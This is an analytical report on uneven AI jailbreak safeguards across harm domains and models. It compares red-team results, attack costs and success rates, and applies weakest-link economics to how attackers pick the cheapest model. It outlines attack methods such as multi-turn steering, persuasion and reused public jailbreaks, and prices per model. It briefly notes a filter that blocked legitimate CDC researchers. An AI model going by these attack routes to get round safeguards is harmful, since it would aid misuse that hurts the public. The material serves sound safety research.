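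These scores do not measure how hard the safeguards were to bypass. Half of each score depends on how a model's outputs compare with other models' outputs in the same category. GLM-5.1's 0.91 therefore partly means that its scams were more dangerous than other models' scams, and only partly that it is more dangerous on scams than on other subjects. The results are better evidence that different models are dangerous in different categories than that any one category is poorly guarded.

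### Open-weight models

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has weak safeguards in every domain tested. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent it harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. It refused every plain request, but three attacks on its safeguards succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every domain.

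The fastest of these attacks took about 15 minutes, close to the 20 minutes that the UK AI Security Institute reports for open-weight models. Someone had already published it on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked on the new one unchanged. The other two took about 45 and 150 minutes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft the harmful requests for its own leaderboard.

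Testing whether a model refuses plain harmful requests can't replace testing it with attacks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every plain request, so by that test alone it would have looked safer than Grok 4.5, which answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

Struppek and colleagues attacked the model through DeepSeek's own online service, without altering its weights. Its safeguards were therefore weak even where the company controlled the model and could have added filters. Because DeepSeek also released the weights, it cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded.

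*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports a large gap between open and closed models within a single domain. In September 2026 the data company Scale AI ran 1,849 human-written cyber misuse prompts on six models. An AI judge counted a response as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model gave violating responses to 44% of the prompts. The rate was below 16% for every closed frontier model and below 1% for the best two.

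Scale's post does not name the models, and the company sells red-teaming to AI developers. It also tested only single-message prompts, so the low rates for closed models might rise in longer conversations. The gap is still hard to dismiss, because Scale gave every model the same prompts. The closed models also differed a good deal from one another.

In Cisco's tests, the worst closed model was nearly as easy to break as the worst open-weight one. Cisco attacked 15 closed models in conversations of several turns, with success rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. The highest rate was for Grok 4.1 Fast without its reasoning mode, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, the highest rate was 92.78%, for Mistral Large-2.

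The UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models took about as long to break as closed models from less careful providers. Keeping the weights private lets a company add strong safeguards, but gives little protection if the company doesn't add them. For an attacker choosing a model, the main difference is between the few well-defended closed models and all the others.

### Whether newer models are safer

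A newer model may have stronger or weaker safeguards than the one it replaces. The institute's 40-fold rise over six months is the best case. The two companies with robust safeguards in FAR.AI's test were also consistent across models, as testing found no universal jailbreaks in the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 either.

Fable 5.1 seems to have weaker safeguards overall than Fable 5. One-shot persuasion succeeded on 7.63% of requests to Fable 5.1, up from 0.42% for Fable 5. In child safety, however, the adaptive attack's success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. The size of the overall decline is uncertain because the tester used a newer and possibly more skilled attacking model against Fable 5.1. Retesting Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question.

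Greater ability alone gives a model little protection against attacks. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in ability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097).

Rankings of models can go out of date within months. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a network security company, added the new models to its security index in August. Claude Fable 5 entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which agrees with FAR.AI's result. A later version of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks a newer model, Grok 4.7 High, third. The index gives each model a single security score, so it can't show whether SpaceXAI improved security in every domain or only some. FAR.AI's July prices are probably wrong for today's Grok.

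### Why the results seem to conflict

Test results appear to conflict most on biology. FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute both found it to be the best-guarded domain. But in July 2026 Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026).

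The attack success rate of up to 88% in the article's headline is almost certainly not a biology result. It matches the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast in Cisco's May report, which covered all kinds of harmful content, and Grok is not one of the three chatbots Constantin names.

Cisco's and FAR.AI's results still conflict in part because they used different definitions of a break. Cisco showed that a user could obtain some information about biological weapons, while FAR.AI looked for a universal jailbreak. A chatbot that gives a single bad answer can fail Cisco's test and still pass FAR.AI's.

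Success rates also depend on the form of the attack. Cisco's researchers steered each conversation gradually. In their May tests, the success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.1% with single messages to 73.4% in conversation, and the rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 2.2% to 11.2%. FAR.AI's attacks were static, so its method would miss a weakness that appears only when the attacker responds to what the model has just written.

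The systems tested may also have differed. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are product names that each cover several models, and companies reserve their strongest safeguards for some of those models. Finding a weaker biology filter on an older or smaller model would not contradict finding a strong one on the flagship.

The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and it claims only that the best biology safeguards took hours to break. Cisco's finding would contradict that claim if the same steering worked quickly on most biology requests to a well-defended model. A few successful conversations don't establish this, but they do show that biology safeguards can still fail. Constantin also reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, so a filter can stop legitimate experts and still let some harmful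 requests through.

A similar difference in method explains the mixed results for Anthropic's models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, while *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface* records 620 harmful answers from it. Nearly all of those came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies or tried to persuade it. Fixed disguises for the request, which are closer to FAR.AI's approach, succeeded in only 17 of 46,956 attempts. Getting through on a few percent of requests also doesn't amount to a universal jailbreak, though for some harms an attacker may need only one answer.

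The best way to measure a safeguard depends on how many answers an attacker needs. Someone developing a biological weapon needs many accurate answers, so a sensible measure is how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak. Someone who wants one convincing scam message needs only one answer, so the success rate per request is a better measure. Fable 5.1 failed on 13.5% of requests about fraud and other crime. None of these tests measured how hard fraud safeguards are to break, so a developer cannot yet compare its fraud and biology safeguards on the same scale.

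## Why some domains are guarded better than others

Four factors likely explain why biology is better guarded than other domains. Developers build filters for particular harms, and some harmful requests are easier than others to tell from innocent ones. Safety training also covers some harms more thoroughly than others, and each company chooses which of its models get its best defences.

A model's general ability explains very little of its resistance to attack. The UK AI Security Institute found an R² of 0.097 between the two, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.3, and concludes that safeguards depend mostly on the effort a developer puts into them. Greater ability can also help an attacker, for instance if the main model understands a language that the smaller model monitoring it does not. The comparison gives each model a single resistance score, so it can't explain gaps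 between domains, but it gives little reason to expect that weak domains will catch up just because models improve.

### Filters built for one domain

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published a safety framework, a set of rules that link what a model can do to the safeguards it needs. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, the company tests a model for dangerous abilities in a few named domains. If the results pass an alert level, staff assess how close the model is to a "critical capability level", at which it could contribute to severe harm if it had no safeguards. They then plan and test safeguards. The company releases a model that has reached the critical level only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. This process does not apply to domains for which the company has set no such level.

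The table shows which kinds of misuse the companies' frameworks cover. The Anthropic column lists the threats in the company's August 2026 risk report, which its policy requires.

| Kind of misuse | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | In part | Yes |
| Cyberattack | No | Yes | Yes |
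| Large-scale manipulation | No | In part | Yes |
| Fraud, harassment, child abuse material | No | No | No |

All three companies also assess dangers that don't require a malicious user, such as a model escaping human control. Google DeepMind leaves other risks to Google's general AI policies.

OpenAI's entries combine two documents. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company still calls the foundation of its approach, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new laws, adds nuclear and radiological weapons and manipulation, but OpenAI's work on both is at an early stage. The second framework states that the company mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats and puts biology first in its testing because the potential harm is greatest. For nuclear weapons, it cites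 other barriers, such as classified information and the difficulty of obtaining fissile material.

Anthropic (2026) reports that it developed its input and output classifiers to comply with its own policy, which at the time required stronger protection, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, once a model reached a capability threshold. It turned on the new safeguards in May 2025, and some other companies have since built similar bioweapon classifiers. This is Anthropic's own account of its influence, but it fits FAR.AI's finding that biology is the only domain all four tested companies filter heavily.

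Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution, without clear evidence that its models had crossed the threshold. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, but longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results. Anthropic has kept working on the safeguards. Between April and September 2026, it ran bug bounties, which reward people for finding flaws, against its biological weapons classifiers. It also built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bug bounties on three generations of the classifiers.

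Cybersecurity now seems to be following biology. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cyber. Anthropic gave Fable 5 cyber filters even though its risk report leaves cyber out, so things other than a framework can also prompt a company to build filters.

A buyer can't infer from a developer's published framework which domains have a working filter. Google DeepMind's framework puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in one category and also covers cyberattacks. But when FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's systems blocked almost no plain requests outside biology. Gemini may not have reached the framework's thresholds for the other domains, or Google may have relied on refusal training for them.

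### What changed between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5

The best evidence for targeted effort comes from comparing two versions of one company's model. Timm and colleagues ran the same 500 expert-built attacks on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3 and, two weeks later, on Grok 4.5. In biology, ten of the attacks were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.3, and none were against Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the number stayed about the same or rose. The random search also found more universal jailbreaks overall against Grok 4.5.

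The change most likely came from work SpaceXAI did on biology in particular, perhaps through the filter that blocked 82% of plain biology requests to Grok 4.5. A general improvement in safety would probably have lowered the numbers in several domains. Dual use can't explain the change, since biology had as many legitimate uses in July as it had when the company released Grok 4.3.

That is still an inference, because the test doesn't show what SpaceXAI changed. Ten attacks out of 500 is also a small number. If those ten were variations on one idea, a single fix could have stopped them all, and the fall from ten to zero would reflect less work than it seems to.

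### Dual use and the price of a filter

A filter blocks fewer legitimate requests in a domain where few innocent people ask similar questions. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that this makes some categories of misuse easier to defend against.

The rarer harmful requests are, the more benign requests a filter blocks for each harmful one it catches. Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of benign ones. The table shows what happens to 100,000 requests.

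| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful requests stopped | Benign requests blocked | Benign blocked per harmful stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | about 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | about 10.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5 | about 1,000 | about 105 |

The filter is equally accurate in every row. In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful:

benign blocked per harmful stopped = false-block rate × (1 − p) ÷ (catch rate × p)

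If only 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, the developer would have to cut the false-block rate from 1% to about 0.1% to get back to one benign request blocked for each harmful request stopped.

Dual use makes filtering harder, because harmful and benign requests look alike. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful. A filter that had to block 5% of benign requests to catch 95% of harmful ones would block about 53 benign requests for each harmful one it stopped. Fraud may be an extreme case. A message telling a customer that a supplier's bank details have changed could be a scam or ordinary office work, and the text may be identical. Timm and colleagues kept requests out of their technical test set if removing the stated purpose would make them harmless. A fraud test built by the same rule would exclude many of the most realistic requests.

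It also matters which users the filter blocks by mistake. If 2% of all benign requests were about biology and every false block fell on one of them, a false-block rate of 1% overall would stop half of all benign biology requests. Biologists would be angry, but most customers would not notice. A fraud filter with the same error rate would interrupt people writing invoices and payment reminders, and there are probably far more of them than biologists.

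Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 suggests that even a biology filter can divert many requests unnecessarily. After the company relaxed its filter, diverted requests fell by 85%. By Anthropic's own later judgement, then, the original filter had diverted more than five requests unnecessarily for each one that the relaxed filter still diverts.

Dual use affects how much a safeguard inconveniences legitimate users, but it doesn't determine which domains are well guarded. Biology has many legitimate uses and is still the best-guarded domain. The radiological and nuclear domain has some ordinary uses in hospitals and power stations, but few people have an innocent reason to ask how to build a nuclear weapon. Yet Google blocked none of FAR.AI's plain radiological and nuclear requests, and SpaceXAI blocked 6%. Anthropic blocked every plain request in all five domains with Fable 5, so a company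 can filter a dual-use domain if it is willing to annoy some customers.

### Uneven training data

Refusal training can leave gaps between domains even in a model without filters. Ehghaghi and colleagues found their fivefold spread between harassment and cybercrime in a small open-weight model, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training.

The extra training helped most with harassment, misinformation and general harm. But it made the model less safe on cybercrime and other illegal activities, where attackers got more harmful answers per unit of computing power than from the original model. A third category also got worse, but it is unclear which, because the paper's text lists chemical and biological weapons while a figure caption lists misinformation.

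Ehghaghi and colleagues think training data is the likely reason some domains are guarded better than others. They cite earlier research on safety datasets that covered some types of harm more than three times as much as others. A model that sees many examples of harassment and few of cybercrime would plausibly learn to refuse harassment more reliably.

Another result from the same model fits this explanation. Its extra safety training used attacks written in ordinary language. An attack that adds computer-generated strings of characters succeeded 36% of the time against the original model and 67% of the time against the safety-trained one. Training seems to protect a model mainly against inputs that resemble its examples.

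However, this study did not test how changing the mix of training data affects each category. Some kinds of request may be harder to learn to refuse, and dual use could be one reason. Training the same model twice, once on the usual data and once on equal amounts of data for each harm, would separate the two explanations.

Uneven data is also a poor explanation for why commercial models guard biology best. In the small model, which had no added filters, harassment was the best-protected category. The extra protection in biology more likely comes from the companies' filters, although training may account for some of the differences between domains that have no dedicated filter.

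### Which models get the best defences

Companies also choose where to apply their safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute cites this choice as one reason some recent models are much easier to break than others. The choice mainly creates gaps between models, but it can also widen gaps between domains, because a company can add a filter for one harm to its flagship model and leave it off a cheaper one.

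The clearest example is Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same weights, so the difference in their protection can't come from the model's ability or its training data. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), tests before release found a large advance in offensive cyber ability, and Anthropic delayed general release until Fable 5's safeguards were ready.

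Filters can also be missing from part of a company's operations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biology classifiers did not run on those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic was strengthening the same classifiers for much of that time. Outsiders who tested only the public product could not have discovered the gap.

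Real misuse gives further but weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case involved the Fable or Mythos class. Stronger safeguards may have kept attackers away from the newer models, but attackers also had much less time to use Fable 5, which came out only in June. The report also includes only misuse that Anthropic caught.

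### Is unevenness a fault or a sensible priority?

Developers defend uneven safeguards by arguing that some harms are far worse than others. Google DeepMind (2025) says its framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives five tests for a risk that deserves advance preparation: it should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. An engineered pandemic would meet the last three much more clearly than fraud, which existed long before AI and whose victims can sometimes get their money back.

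The UK AI Security Institute expects any given AI ability to become cheaper to reproduce, until some models have it without good safeguards. Strong defences on the leading models delay that point, which gives governments and laboratories time to prepare. Preparation matters most for irreversible harms. Every filter also blocks some legitimate work, so a developer has reason to accept that drawback first where the possible harm is greatest.

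One objection to the frameworks is that their idea of severity leaves out harm that builds up gradually. OpenAI's definition includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". If fraudsters used a model to take $10,000 from each of 100,000 people in separate scams, the victims would lose $1 billion in total, but no single incident would come near the threshold. In 2026 Anthropic disrupted fraud, surveillance and influence operations, as well as cyberattacks and biological misuse. Harms such as fraud are already happening, whereas the case for guarding against biological misuse rests mostly on what might happen.

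Another problem with requiring that a risk be measurable is that companies may go on neglecting harms that are hard to measure because few people have tried. OpenAI is still developing a way to assess manipulation and considers monitoring after release a better remedy than testing beforehand. That may be right for influence operations, which show up as patterns across many accounts.

Even people who accept the focus on catastrophe disagree about which risks it should cover. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Zvi Mowshowitz calls it odd to leave cyber risks out of the main threats. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks that in practice Anthropic needs to deal with them.

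Severity justifies giving biology the strongest safeguards, but it does much less to justify leaving another domain open to cheap attacks. Timm and colleagues point out that developers could prevent the weaknesses they found with publicly described methods that other companies already use, and Anthropic describes the cost of its own chemical and biological safeguards as reasonable. Google would find its chemical weapons safeguards the hardest to defend as a matter of priorities. Its framework puts chemical and biological weapons in the same category, yet FAR.AI estimated that an attacker could find a universal chemical jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro for about $300.

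## When the weakest point decides the risk, and when it does not

Gemini 3.1 Pro's chemical safeguards are easy to break, but its biology safeguards are not. Whether the weak safeguard makes the strong one pointless depends on how the two combine. Economists worked out the main possibilities decades ago for goods that a whole community shares.

### Three ways for efforts to combine

Economists usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared this with two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest contribution, as with a chain in which each person forges one link. Under the best-shot rule, it gets only the largest, as when many people try for one prize and a single success is enough for everybody. If x₁ to xₙ are the individual contributions and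 X is what the community gets:

- sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these rules to computer systems and illustrates them with city walls. Suppose three crews have enough stone to raise walls of 2, 5 and 8 metres. If they build on top of one another, the city gets a 15-metre wall. If each crew builds one stretch of a single ring, attackers will climb the 2-metre stretch. If each crew builds a complete ring, one inside another, only the 8-metre ring matters, because a ladder that clears it also clears the others.

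The table shows what the city gains from three more metres of stone.

| Who gets the extra 3 metres | Sum | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15 | 2 | 8 |
| The 2-metre crew | 18 | 5 | 8 |
| The 5-metre crew | 18 | 2 | 8 |
| The 8-metre crew | 18 | 2 | 11 |

AI safeguards can follow any of these rules. An attacker has to get past every layer of defence around a single model. If each layer takes separate work, the attacker's effort adds up across layers. If the trick that beats the hardest layer also beats the rest, the attacker only needs the effort of beating that one. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave warns of this problem, since monitors that read a model's internal activity can make several defences depend on the same signals. When rival companies offer similar models,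 an attacker needs to get past only one of them, so the weakest decides the risk. This rule fits harm domains less well, because people who attack in different domains may want different things.

### Who sets the level of the weakest link

In Varian's model, each participant weighs the cost of effort against the value of a system that works:

payoff = chance that the system works × value to the participant − cost of effort

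Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by doing more than whoever does the least, so the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of effort for everyone.

Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about this rule, since anyone who slacks off lowers the total directly and can't rely on others to make up for it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the idea on people in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. As theory predicted, free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule.

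Varian shows that identical participants choose the right level of effort however many there are, but that unequal ones do too little. Suppose another unit of security costs two companies $1 million each and a third company $4 million. Together they would do best to keep adding security until another unit is worth only $2 million to each, which is the average cost. But the third company stops as soon as another unit is worth less than $4 million to it, and the others then have no reason to go further.

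AI developers can respond very differently to similar security reports. Gleave says that when FAR.AI reported what it considered a severe universal jailbreak, one developer replied that the problem was not on its roadmap, while another treated the same kind of finding as a top priority. In a weakest-link system, the first developer would determine the level of protection for everyone.

Adding developers makes this worse because it raises the chance that at least one is indifferent. If each capable model had a 20% chance of being poorly guarded, the chance of at least one poorly guarded model would be 59% with four models and 89% with ten.

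Varian's remedy is a legal standard of care. Under the weakest-link rule, a negligence rule can produce the right effort, because a party that meets the standard owes nothing and everybody has the same level to aim for. Making careless parties pay for every failure does not generally do so. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is similar in spirit. Timm and colleagues ask that no known or easily found combination of common jailbreaks work reliably on weapons or cyberattack requests. FAR.AI can't enforce the standard, but it suggests that governments could require it of the companies they buy from.

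Anthropic and OpenAI already have much stronger safeguards than the weakest developer. In a pure weakest-link system, where the weakest developer's safeguards alone determine the risk, the extra spending would be wasted. The two companies may be doing it to protect their reputations. Their safeguards may also prevent harm that less capable models could not have caused, in which case the weakest-link rule describes only part of the risk.

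### Waiting for attacks to reveal the weak point

A defender who wants to strengthen the weakest link has to know where it is. Böhme and Moore (2010) study a defender who doesn't, in a model they call the iterated weakest link. The defender can pay to block each possible attack, but has only a rough idea of what each would cost the attacker. The attacker knows the true costs and uses the cheapest profitable attack. The defender then sees the result and can add defences in the next round.

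Their numerical example has 25 possible attacks. The cheapest is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, and each of the others $1,000 more than the one before. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. A defender who is sure of these figures blocks the eleven cheapest attacks. The next would cost $26,000, so an attacker who gains only what the defender loses would lose money by attacking.

The table shows how the best strategy changes as the defender becomes less certain. The last two columns apply to a defender who can add defences later.

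| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences, with only one chance to invest | Defences at the start, with later chances | Rounds with an attack | Return on security spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

At an uncertainty of 1, a defender who can invest only once buys twelve defences and earns a return of 31.2%. A defender who starts with nine and waits to buy more suffers more attacks but earns 52.8%, because they spend less on defences that nobody would have tested. At an uncertainty of 4 or more, a defender who can invest only once blocks nothing. Böhme and Moore conclude that leaving known weaknesses open for a while can be rational.

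Their real-world example is British payment cards. When banks began to require a chip and a PIN, fraud in shops fell, as the banks expected. But fraudsters moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases that didn't require the physical card faster than the banks had foreseen. Many banks then introduced card readers for online payments.

A developer could reasonably treat some kinds of spam or petty fraud this way, provided that its monitoring catches the attacks. The strategy is much harder to justify for biological weapons. In the numerical example, each attack destroys 2.5% of an asset worth $1 million, so the defender can absorb the loss and learn from the attack. A successful biological attack could do more damage than any later improvement could make up for. Böhme and Moore also count only the defender's own losses, whereas AI misuse mostly harms people other than the developer. They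 accept that governments may need to act on losses to others.

Developers can also pay to find their weak points before attackers do. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) adds this option to the iterated model as early security work that reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs. Red-teaming serves the same purpose for AI safeguards.

### Across models, attackers can choose the cheapest

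Within one harm domain, an attacker who is free to choose a model faces this cost:

attacker's cost = the minimum, over all sufficiently capable models, of (cost to break + cost of switching)

A model is sufficiently capable if it can do what the attacker needs. The table shows an attacker's cheapest option for two kinds of task, leaving out switching costs. It applies the formula to FAR.AI's cyber prices, which are $206 for Grok 4.5, $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and over $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

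| Change in safeguards | Task that all four models can do | Task that only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | $206 | Over $14,200 |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol become twice as hard to break | $206 | Over $28,400 |
| Grok 4.5 rises to the level of Fable 5 | $581 | Over $14,200 |
| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both rise to that level | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Fable 5 falls to the level of Grok 4.5 | $206 | $206 |

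For the easier task, further work on the two strongest models would not raise the attacker's cost. That cost would rise by $375 if only SpaceXAI improved Grok, not at all if only Google improved Gemini, and by more than $13,900 if both did, so most of the benefit depends on the two companies acting together.

For the harder task, the risk depends on the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because the models that are easily broken can't do it. If either developer let its safeguards weaken, attackers could gain an ability they didn't have before.

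It is hard to know how many tasks belong in each column. In August 2026, F5 Labs gave Fable 5 an average capability score of 59.9% and a security score of 98, and gave Grok 4.5 scores of 53.8% and 45. A model that is nearly as capable and much less secure is probably good enough for most attackers. But the average capability score doesn't measure hacking skill, and the models may differ much more on the hardest problems. The advance in offensive cyber ability that led Anthropic to delay Fable 5 suggests that some attackers need the best model.

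The effort of switching models matters mainly when the models have similar safeguards. An attacker ready to target Gemini would save $375 by moving to Grok, and he might not bother if he had to open a new account and adapt his tools. An attacker facing Fable 5 would save about $14,000 or more, which would justify a lot of effort.

Open-weight models can be permanent weak points because, as Struppek and colleagues point out, a shared bypass for such a model keeps working indefinitely. Once a poorly guarded open-weight model can do a harmful task, better safeguards on other models can no longer make that task harder for attackers. Those safeguards still protect against harmful tasks the open model can't do, but there are fewer of these as open models improve.

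The minimum predicts which model a cost-conscious attacker will choose, but not whether he will give up. In Varian's analysis of a contest between an attacker and a defender, the attacker gives up when the ratio of his cost of effort to his potential gain is higher than the defender's. A gang that expects a $1 million ransom is unlikely to give up over $14,200, and the risk of getting caught may matter more to it than the price.

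### Across domains, harms add up

Within one model, the risks from different domains add up:

expected harm = the sum, over all domains, of (attackers × chance of success × damage per success)

The following figures are invented.

| Harm domain | Attackers | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 2 | 1% | $10 billion | $200 million |
| Cyber | 500 | 20% | $1 million | $100 million |
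| Fraud | 20,000 | 80% | $5,000 | $80 million |
| **Total** | | | | **$380 million** |

Fraud is by far the weakest domain here, but it causes the least harm. Halving the fraudsters' chance of success would prevent $40 million of damage, while halving the biological attackers' chance would prevent $100 million. With 100,000 fraudsters instead of 20,000, fraud would cause $400 million of damage and become the largest risk. In either case, the damage from fraud is a reason to improve the fraud safeguards, regardless of how strong the biology safeguards are.

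A weak domain can undermine a strong one under any of three conditions:

- blocked attackers change their aims
- one jailbreak opens several domains
- help in the weak domain serves a harm in the strong one

### Do attackers change their aims?

Gleave thinks most blocked attackers don't switch to another type of harm. He told The Cognitive Revolution that harm domains are "meant to map onto different kinds of threat actors". In his view, people who want to hack for ransom or espionage are mostly not the people who want to build bombs. If he is right, blocking one group adds few attackers to the other, and the sum is the right formula.

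This assumption about attackers is plausible, but Gleave offers it as the reason for the test's design and gives no data on how attackers behave. In its summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI expects some refused attackers to settle for something less severe, so it does not treat attackers' aims as entirely fixed.

Gleave's example also separates cyberattacks from explosives, which is the easy case. Someone who wants to kill many people might accept a chemical, biological, radiological or explosive weapon. These weapons are then substitutes, just as rival models are, and the weakest safeguard decides the risk. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attacker could avoid the biology safeguards and break the chemical ones, the cheapest of the four to break, for $307. Google's biology safeguards would not prevent an attack, but they may still prevent the worst outcome, because a chemical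 attack would probably kill fewer people than an engineered pandemic.

The claim may also fit individuals better than organisations, because a group with many members can pursue several aims at once. Gleave cites Cambridge University research that found the terrorist group Boko Haram had used AI models to troubleshoot explosives and plan logistics.

Blocked attackers who switch to a much smaller harm add little to the total damage. In the invented example, 400 of the 500 cyberattackers fail. If half of those 400 turned to fraud, they would cause another $800,000 of damage, which is 1% of what the fraudsters already cause. A developer should worry more about pairs of domains that serve the same purpose and do similar damage.

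### Does one jailbreak open several domains?

Many jailbreaks work in more than one domain, especially those that experts build. Timm and colleagues counted how many of their five domains each universal jailbreak opened in the two weaker models. Most jailbreaks from the random search opened only one. Many more of the expert-built ones opened three or more, and Gleave recalls that the widest opened four. The red-teamer had not tuned the attacks to any domain, so a deliberate search for broad jailbreaks might find more.

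The components partly explain this. Some raised the success rate in every domain and in both weak models, while others helped only in some domains. An experienced attacker knows which ones work broadly, so the better the attacker, the less safely a developer can treat domains as separate.

Biology was the exception, at least in Grok 4.5, where none of the red-teamer's 385 universal jailbreaks got past the biology safeguards. If they were independent draws, the 3/n rule would mean that at most about 0.8% of such jailbreaks also work on biology. An attacker would then need at least 128 of them, on average, to find one that did. The real share could be higher, because the attacks share components and FAR.AI's grader missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. Even so, Grok's weaknesses in other domains seem to be of little use to someone who wants to break its biology safeguards.

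The most likely reason is that biology has its own filter. Refusal training relies on the same model in every domain, so a trick that defeats it in one domain may defeat it in others. A biology filter adds a separate check that the trick was not designed to pass. If this is right, a dedicated filter strengthens its own domain and also stops weaknesses in other domains from spreading to it.

FAR.AI left out fraud, so its counts don't show whether an easy fraud jailbreak would also work on cyber requests. A developer could find out with little effort by trying every successful jailbreak on requests from all the other domains.

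### Can help in a weak domain serve a harm in a strong one?

A harmful project usually has several steps, and some may fall in a weakly guarded domain or in no domain at all. Forged paperwork, for instance, could help someone buy restricted equipment. Gleave describes how Boko Haram's fighters used AI advice on motorbike stunts to jump over the trenches around army bases, and he does not expect models to refuse such requests. FAR.AI's test would not reveal how steps in different domains connect, because it scored each request only within its own domain.

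An attacker can choose among models, but he has to complete every step his project requires. If a safeguard blocks one essential step and he has no other way to complete it, the project fails, even if the rest is easy. This is the best-shot rule, which favours the defender. Weak fraud safeguards undermine strong biology safeguards only if they give the attacker a way around the blocked step, perhaps by letting him use a model to trick someone into supplying what he was refused.

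Some attackers may be missing only one step. Gleave says that developers and testers perhaps pay too much attention to universal jailbreaks, because a single answer about a key step could be very valuable. For these attackers, the relevant safeguard is the one that covers the missing step, whichever domain that step belongs to.

### "Only as safe as its weakest model"

According to the full title of FAR.AI's summary, frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. The text makes the more careful claim that security "greatly depends on the weakest collection of reachable, frontier models".

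There is a good case for the slogan. The price of a cyber jailbreak differs at least 69-fold between Grok 4.5 and the two strongest models, a gap that far exceeds any likely switching cost. The components of many working jailbreaks are public. Account restrictions are also easy to get around. Gleave says that everyone he knows in China has a Claude account, even though Anthropic bars people there from opening one. He describes account bans in general as weak because resellers make new accounts cheap.

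The claim that the weakest point decides the risk is wrong about attackers who need abilities that only the best-guarded models have. It also depends on every blocked attacker looking for a more weakly guarded model. Suppose 1,000 people seek help with a cyberattack. At first, 900 use well-guarded models, where 2% succeed, and 100 use a weakly guarded model, where 80% succeed. Some of those who fail on the well-guarded models then try the weakly guarded one.

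| Share of blocked attackers who switch | Attackers who succeed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98 |
| 10% | about 169 |
| 50% | about 451 |
| 100% | about 804 |

If every model were weak, about 800 attacks would succeed. The weakest point therefore does decide the risk if everyone switches. If only 10% switch, the strong safeguards stop nearly four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, even though a weak model is available to everyone.

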